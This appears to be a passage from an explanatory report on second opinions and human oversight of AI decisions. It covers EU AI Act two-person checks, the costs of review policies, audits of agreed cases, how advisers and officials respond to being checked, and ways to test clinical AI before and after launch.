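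Asking another doctor could delay treatment that works only if given promptly. The second doctor might also suggest a third treatment, such as a clot-dissolving drug, which would leave no majority. Pozzi and colleagues think Dr. Parker may do better to learn from the AI's advice without accepting it, for instance by choosing a short course of blood thinners.

The example works because the AI and Dr. Parker are really answering different questions. The AI may have seen only the scan, while Dr. Parker has also spoken to the patient. They may also agree about every fact but weigh the risk of a new clot against the risk of a serious bleed differently. More evidence could settle the disagreement if one of them has missed something, but not if they disagree about how much bleeding risk this patient should accept, which is partly up to the patient.

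Simply deferring to the AI or overruling it would also miss these differences. Doctors who defer may be unable to explain the treatment to the patient. Overruling can be dangerous. Pozzi and colleagues give the example of the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers, an English theme park, where a crash seriously injured five people after a human overruled the computerised safety system.

Kempt and Nagel have a partial defence, because they wrote their rule for diagnosis and Dr. Parker's problem concerns treatment. A second physician can usually help determine whether a patient has a clot. The rule could also make an exception for emergencies. Pozzi and colleagues accept that a second opinion is sometimes the right response, so they disagree only about whether it should be the default. That default seems reasonable when a diagnosis has a clear answer and there is time to consult, but it is much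 harder to defend for treatments that depend on what the patient values.

Leaving consultation entirely to the doctor's discretion also has a drawback, given the evidence on blame. When the hospital's protocol requires a second opinion, a doctor can consult a colleague without admitting doubt, and has the colleague's reasoning on record if the patient later sues.

### Two-person checks in European law

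Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act makes a second opinion compulsory in one narrow area, remote biometric identification. This means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing their faces with a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with suitable competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, such as a face scan that unlocks a door.

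This rule applies even when the first checker agrees with the AI, unlike Kempt and Nagel's. It is also stricter than a majority vote, since either checker can block a match. Suppose a system produces 100 matches, half of them wrong, and each checker judges 90% of matches correctly.

| Who must confirm | Correct matches confirmed | Wrong matches confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 45 | 5 |
| Two people with independent errors | 40.5 | 0.5 |

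The second checker removes nine in ten of the remaining wrong matches, but also removes a few correct ones. This is worthwhile when a wrong match could lead the police to detain an innocent person. The real benefit is probably smaller, because a lookalike who fools one checker is more likely to fool another, and both start from the AI's proposed match. The check also doesn't help with people the system fails to recognise.

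The main exception is that the two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The protection therefore depends heavily on what each country decides, in some of the areas where a wrong match can do the most harm. Biometric Update's *New compromise on AI Act redefines biometric recognition conditions* describes how a draft widened the exemption during the negotiations.

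The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, together with the Act's other rules for high-risk systems, but amendments that year delayed it. Under the deal described in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the obligations for high-risk uses apply from 2 December 2027. The European Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when technical standards were available, but Parliament and the Council insisted on a fixed date, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains.

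Even then, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the high-risk rules will cover systems already on the market only if someone substantially modifies them after the start date. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030.

The Act has no two-person rule for other high-risk systems, including many used in medicine, but Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to disregard or override its output. That power will be less useful in practice if using it makes them easier to blame.

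## What does a policy cost, and how can it be checked in use?

The EU's two-person rule for face recognition applies whatever the second checker costs. Most organisations can choose their own policy, and they can measure how much reviewer time it takes, how long it delays decisions, how many false alarms it causes and how often people give up right answers after hearing another opinion.

### Counting the costs

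The table compares four policies in the 10,000-case example, where the person and the AI make independent errors. The second row uses the switching rates that Berger and colleagues found in real data, and the third uses the accuracy of their simulated second person.

| Policy | Human judgements | Person's mistakes corrected | Person's right answers lost | Final right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
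| Person alone | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 8,000 |
| Person answers, then sees the AI's advice | 10,000, plus a second look at 2,600 | 612 | 160 | 8,452 |
| A second person settles disagreements | 12,600 | 1,278 | 424 | 8,854 |
| The AI's answer stands | 0 | 1,800 | 800 | 9,000 |

Each policy that corrects more mistakes here also loses more right answers.

To weigh time against errors, Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, proposes calculating how costly an error must be before the saved time is no longer worth it:

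break-even cost of an error = time saved per case / additional errors per case

If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per 100 tasks, it saves time overall only if each error takes less than 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes to deal with. In the running example, the second person prevents one error for every six or seven extra judgements. At five minutes per judgement, dropping the second person would save time overall only if an error took less than about 32 minutes to deal with, so most hospitals would surely keep them.

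This calculation requires an independent check of the finished work, because careless reviewing also saves time. Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft with two wrong figures. One finds and fixes both in 34 minutes, while the other approves the draft in 6. Someone who timed them without checking their work would prefer the second analyst.

Whose time a policy uses also matters. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* estimated that using AI as the second reader would save 115,973 screening reads across five services but add 4,668 arbitrations, which often fall to senior staff. Britain is already short of almost 2,000 clinical radiologists, a 29% shortfall, according to Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists*.

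Delay can grow much faster than workload. If an arbitration panel is busy 60% of the time, a 53% rise in caseload, as in Warren and colleagues' study, would make it busy 92% of the time. In the simplest model of a queue, where cases arrive at random, the average wait is b / (1 − b) times the length of a review, where b is the share of time the panel is busy. The wait would rise from 1.5 times the length of a review to about 11 times. Many panels meet on fixed days, which this model doesn't cover, so a hospital should measure the time from first reading to final decision directly.

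### When equal accuracy is misleading

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 cases need action, and two policies each get 9,000 cases right. The cautious policy misses 50 cases and raises 950 false alarms, while the strict one misses 250 and raises 750. The table shows the total harm from each policy, counting the less serious kind of error as 1.

| How bad the errors are | Cautious policy | Strict policy |
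|---|---|---|
| Both equally bad | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A miss is 10 times as bad | 1,450 | 3,250 |
| A false alarm is 10 times as bad | 9,550 | 7,750 |

The cautious policy is much better for cancer screening, where a miss can be fatal, but the strict one is better when a false alarm means arresting an innocent person.

When some errors matter more than others, the less accurate policy can be the better choice. In the GEMINI study, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, senior readers reviewed again 1,345 mammograms that the AI had flagged. They recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers. The researchers estimate that a stricter threshold would have reduced these figures to 896 additional reviews, 45 recalls and 10 cancers found.

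The stricter setting would therefore have avoided nine false alarms but missed one more cancer. It would also have saved 449 reviews, or about seven hours at the speed of a routine reading. A hospital that considers a missed cancer much more than nine times as bad as an unnecessary recall might still choose the looser setting. But the difference of one cancer could easily be due to chance, so a hospital would want more data before choosing either setting.

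### Mistakes that nobody reviews

In the 10,000-case example, a policy that reviews only disagreements never catches the 200 errors among the 7,400 agreed cases, because nothing in the record distinguishes them from the correct ones.

A hospital can look for these errors by auditing a random sample of agreed cases. A 5% audit would cover 370 cases and find about 10 errors. The other 190 would remain uncorrected, but the hospital could infer that they probably exist. Its estimate of the total would be rough, since finding 10 errors is consistent with a true total between about 100 and 360.

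Correlated errors make the problem worse. In the table, the person is always 80% accurate and the AI 90%, and only the number of errors they share varies.

| Shared errors | Disagreements | Agreed cases | Share of agreed cases that are wrong | Errors found by a 5% audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (independent) | 2,600 | 7,400 | 2.7% | 10 |
| 600 | 1,800 | 8,200 | 7.3% | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 11.1% | 50 |

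As the hidden errors increase, the disagreements decrease. A manager who tracked only the disagreement rate might think the policy was improving.

In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) recommend this kind of audit for AI systems that grade other medical AIs. They say the auditors should not see the grading AI's verdict, since it could sway them too.

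The audit also needs a more reliable standard than one more ordinary opinion. If the auditor is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, they will object to 8 of the 10 wrong answers in the sample but also to 72 of the 360 right ones. An expert panel or later test results would have to show which of those 80 objections are correct.

Another AI would audit cheaply, but it might do the job poorly. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an evaluation in which AI judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. They also show how a high rate of agreement can hide this failure. If 5 of 100 notes are unsafe, a judge that passes all five and wrongly rejects five safe ones still agrees with clinicians on 90% of the notes.

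An organisation that wants to stop checking agreed cases altogether needs a large audit first. A standard rule that Lijo uses gives the number of cases needed to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below a chosen limit. The number is about 3 divided by the limit, provided the audit finds no errors. A limit of 1% therefore requires about 300 cases, and a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000.

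### Advisers who know about the second opinion

These calculations assume that the first opinion would be the same without a second. Sah and Loewenstein (2015), in *Conflicted advice and second opinions*, tested this assumption in four experiments with advisers who had a reason to mislead.

The advisers saw a grid of 900 dots, 301 of them filled, and told another participant how many they thought were filled. That participant saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 for an estimate within 10 of the correct number. In the first three experiments, the researchers told the advisers the correct number but paid them only if the participant guessed too high, and most if the guess was at least 100 too high. A second adviser, when there was one, earned money only if the participant was accurate.

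| Experiment | What the first adviser knew | Average overstatement, in dots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Knew of no second adviser | 105 |
| 1 | There was a second adviser | 173 |
| 2 | No second adviser | 112 |
| 2 | The participant could pay $2 for a second opinion | 173 |
| 2 | The participant would get one free | 183 |
| 3 | A second opinion was available, well informed and cheap | 70 |
| 3 | It was available but poorly informed, expensive or both | 138 |
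| 4 | One round, no second adviser | 46 |
| 4 | One round, with a second adviser | 70 |
| 4 | Possible further rounds, no second adviser | 37 |
| 4 | Possible further rounds, with a second adviser | 31 |

In the first experiment, 78.7% of advisers who knew about the second adviser exaggerated by at least 10 dots, compared with 50.5% of those who did not. The advisers who knew also admitted to caring more about their own payoff. In the second experiment, an optional second opinion increased exaggeration about as much as a guaranteed one.

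The third experiment suggests that advisers exaggerate less when a second opinion is likely to expose them. But every group had a second adviser, so the experiment can't directly show that a good, cheap second opinion makes advisers more honest than having none. In the fourth experiment, the advisers estimated the number themselves and could also earn money for accurate advice. Having a second adviser no longer increased exaggeration when the participant might get to choose whether to return for another round.

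Participants still generally did better with a second opinion. In the first experiment, 48% of those with two advisers gave an accurate estimate, compared with 29% of those with one. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that the worst case may be when a second opinion is available but nobody uses it, so the first adviser exaggerates and nothing corrects the exaggeration. This harm is plausible, but their data don't clearly show it. In the second experiment, 20% of those who declined to buy a second opinion were accurate, about the same as the 21.5% of those who didn't have the option.

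### Do people take less care when an AI will check them?

A radiologist usually has no financial reason to give a wrong answer, but being checked by an AI may change how much effort they make. A reviewer who expects the AI to catch mistakes may look less carefully, or may look more carefully to avoid being corrected. They may also start to favour whichever type of mistake the AI is less likely to expose.

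The best direct evidence comes from professional tennis. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge an official's call, which the Hawk-Eye camera system then upheld or overturned in front of the crowd. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares officials' original calls in 109 matches before the change and 589 after it.

Officials' error rate on balls within 100 mm of the line fell by 1.1 percentage points, which could be chance, but the kind of error changed. The rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 points for balls that landed up to 20 mm out, while the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points for balls that landed up to 20 mm in. This is probably because a wrong "out" call stops play, so if it is overturned, the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, which can start an argument.

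Almog and colleagues calculate that taking officials' reactions to review into account justifies spending 32% more on it if "in" and "out" errors are equally bad and correcting them costs nothing. But those reactions make review less valuable if an uncorrected "in" error is more than about four times as bad as an uncorrected "out" error. The tournaments did not adopt the system at random, and the result was weaker and no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared only events played under both rules.

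Baseball umpires also changed their calls after Major League Baseball introduced a similar challenge system in 2026. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, analysed 8,447 challenges, of which 53.6% succeeded. The strike zone that umpires called moved closer to the system's, but the consistency of their calls only followed its earlier trend. On changeups, one kind of pitch, they wrongly called strikes on 20% of close pitches outside the zone, down from 41%, but missed 18% of close strikes, up from 13%. The league had also changed the definition of the zone, so the threat of correction may not explain the whole shift. After the system overturned a call, umpires tended to adjust during that game, but the researchers detected no adjustment by the next one.

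These officials faced public correction, which may have kept them careful. People working in private may behave differently. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 online workers to write picture captions, telling some that ChatGPT would judge them and others that a graduate student would. Those who expected ChatGPT wrote longer captions in less time (85 seconds compared with 94), and their captions were lower in quality for their length. All the workers expected a judge, so the experiment compares an AI judge with a human one but can't show whether an AI check is better than none.

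Medical evidence is thinner. Penda's clinicians in Kenya seem to have learned to avoid problems that would trigger a red alert, which suggests that expecting a check can improve the first decision. But *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that readers of the scans, especially inexperienced ones, found an AI's double-check reassuring. Many assumed that its makers had tuned it to miss very little, and showed little concern about aneurysms it might overlook.

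AI reviewers can also check too little when they are told that errors are rare. Lijo had an AI check another AI's drafts, each containing nine figures, against company filings. When he told the reviewer that the error rate was a tenth of its true value, it checked seven fewer figures per draft and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none when it was given the true rate. This was one model with explicit instructions about costs, so the result is weak evidence about people, but it is a good reason not to tell an AI reviewer that the primary AI is highly reliable.

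### Testing a policy before and after launch

No single test covers all of these problems.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Local accuracy, number of disagreements, technical faults | How people respond to the AI |
| Randomising by case | The effect of a second opinion on the cases that get one | Changes in habit that carry over to other cases |
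| Randomising by clinician | Those changes in habit as well | Small effects, unless many clinicians take part |
| Logging first answers and reasons for overrides | Mistakes corrected, right answers lost, common causes of disagreement | Mistakes that the person and the AI share |
| Auditing agreed cases | Shared mistakes | Mistakes that the auditor also makes |
| Rechecking after updates | Changes in the AI's accuracy and number of flags | Changes in the patients, if the test uses only old cases |

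In **silent running**, the AI processes live cases, but the people making the decisions don't see its output. *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) recommends it for measuring local performance and choosing risk thresholds. In the London trial of Google's mammography AI, silent running let the researchers reset outdated thresholds before they affected anyone's care. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* acknowledges that proving the system's effectiveness in practice will take more work.

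One problem with silent running is that nobody follows up the AI's flags, so if only the AI suspects a cancer, the hospital may not learn for years whether it was right. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials published from 2015 to 2025, but no formal guidelines for running them. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) adds that the trials varied hugely in how they measured effectiveness.

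Randomising is the best way to find out whether the policy improves decisions. Randomising by case is efficient because each clinician works both with and without the second opinion. But relying on the AI may make a clinician less careful on all cases, and the comparison would then miss the harm. To detect the effects of expecting a check, an organisation should randomise by clinician and tell each one which policy applies.

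That requires a larger trial, because patients who see the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. In Penda's randomised trial, each clinician treated about 94 patients on average. If the correlation between the outcomes of a clinician's patients were only 0.01, the trial's 9,691 patients would give about as precise a result as 5,000 patients with uncorrelated outcomes.

Such trials are rare. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that researchers found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States. Trials also measure averages, which don't show which cases benefit. Lijo reanalysed a trial in which AI slowed software developers by about 19% to 24% on average, and found that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

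Logging people's first answers lets an organisation count how often they abandon a correct one. Their reasons for overriding the AI can also suggest improvements. In the GEMINI study, readers dismissed more than half of the AI's additional flags after looking at the women's earlier mammograms, which suggests that this AI might also benefit from comparing images over time. Stated reasons need some caution, because a clinician worried about blame may record the most defensible one.

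**Rechecking** is necessary whenever the AI changes, and its users may not know that it has. Abou Mrad and colleagues advise treating a vendor's update to the underlying model as a new version even if the product keeps its name. Small changes can have large effects. They cite an audit of AI tools that write medical notes, in which an AI judge confirmed 9.3% of suspected errors under one set of instructions and 79.0% when only the instructions were changed.

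They recommend running the new version on a fixed set of cases with known answers, and having clinicians review fresh cases. The fixed set shows whether the AI has changed, and the fresh cases show whether it still works on current patients. If the number of flags has changed, the hospital should reset the threshold for consulting a second person.

To detect gradual changes, Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest a cumulative-sum chart, which adds up small departures from the expected result. Suppose a weekly audit of 100 agreed cases usually finds three errors. Each week, the hospital subtracts four from the number of errors found and adds the result to a running total, which can't fall below zero. A single week with six errors could easily be chance, but if the usual number doubles to six, the total rises by about two a week and reaches an alarm level of eight in about a month.

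The US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers plan some updates to medical AI in advance. Abou Mrad and colleagues note that the agency's 2025 guidance on these plans calls for a justified standard of truth and test data kept separate from development. They add that hospitals should decide beforehand what would make them withdraw an update, and should test the fallback. Switching off a faulty AI can be dangerous if it also sent urgent cases to the front of the queue.
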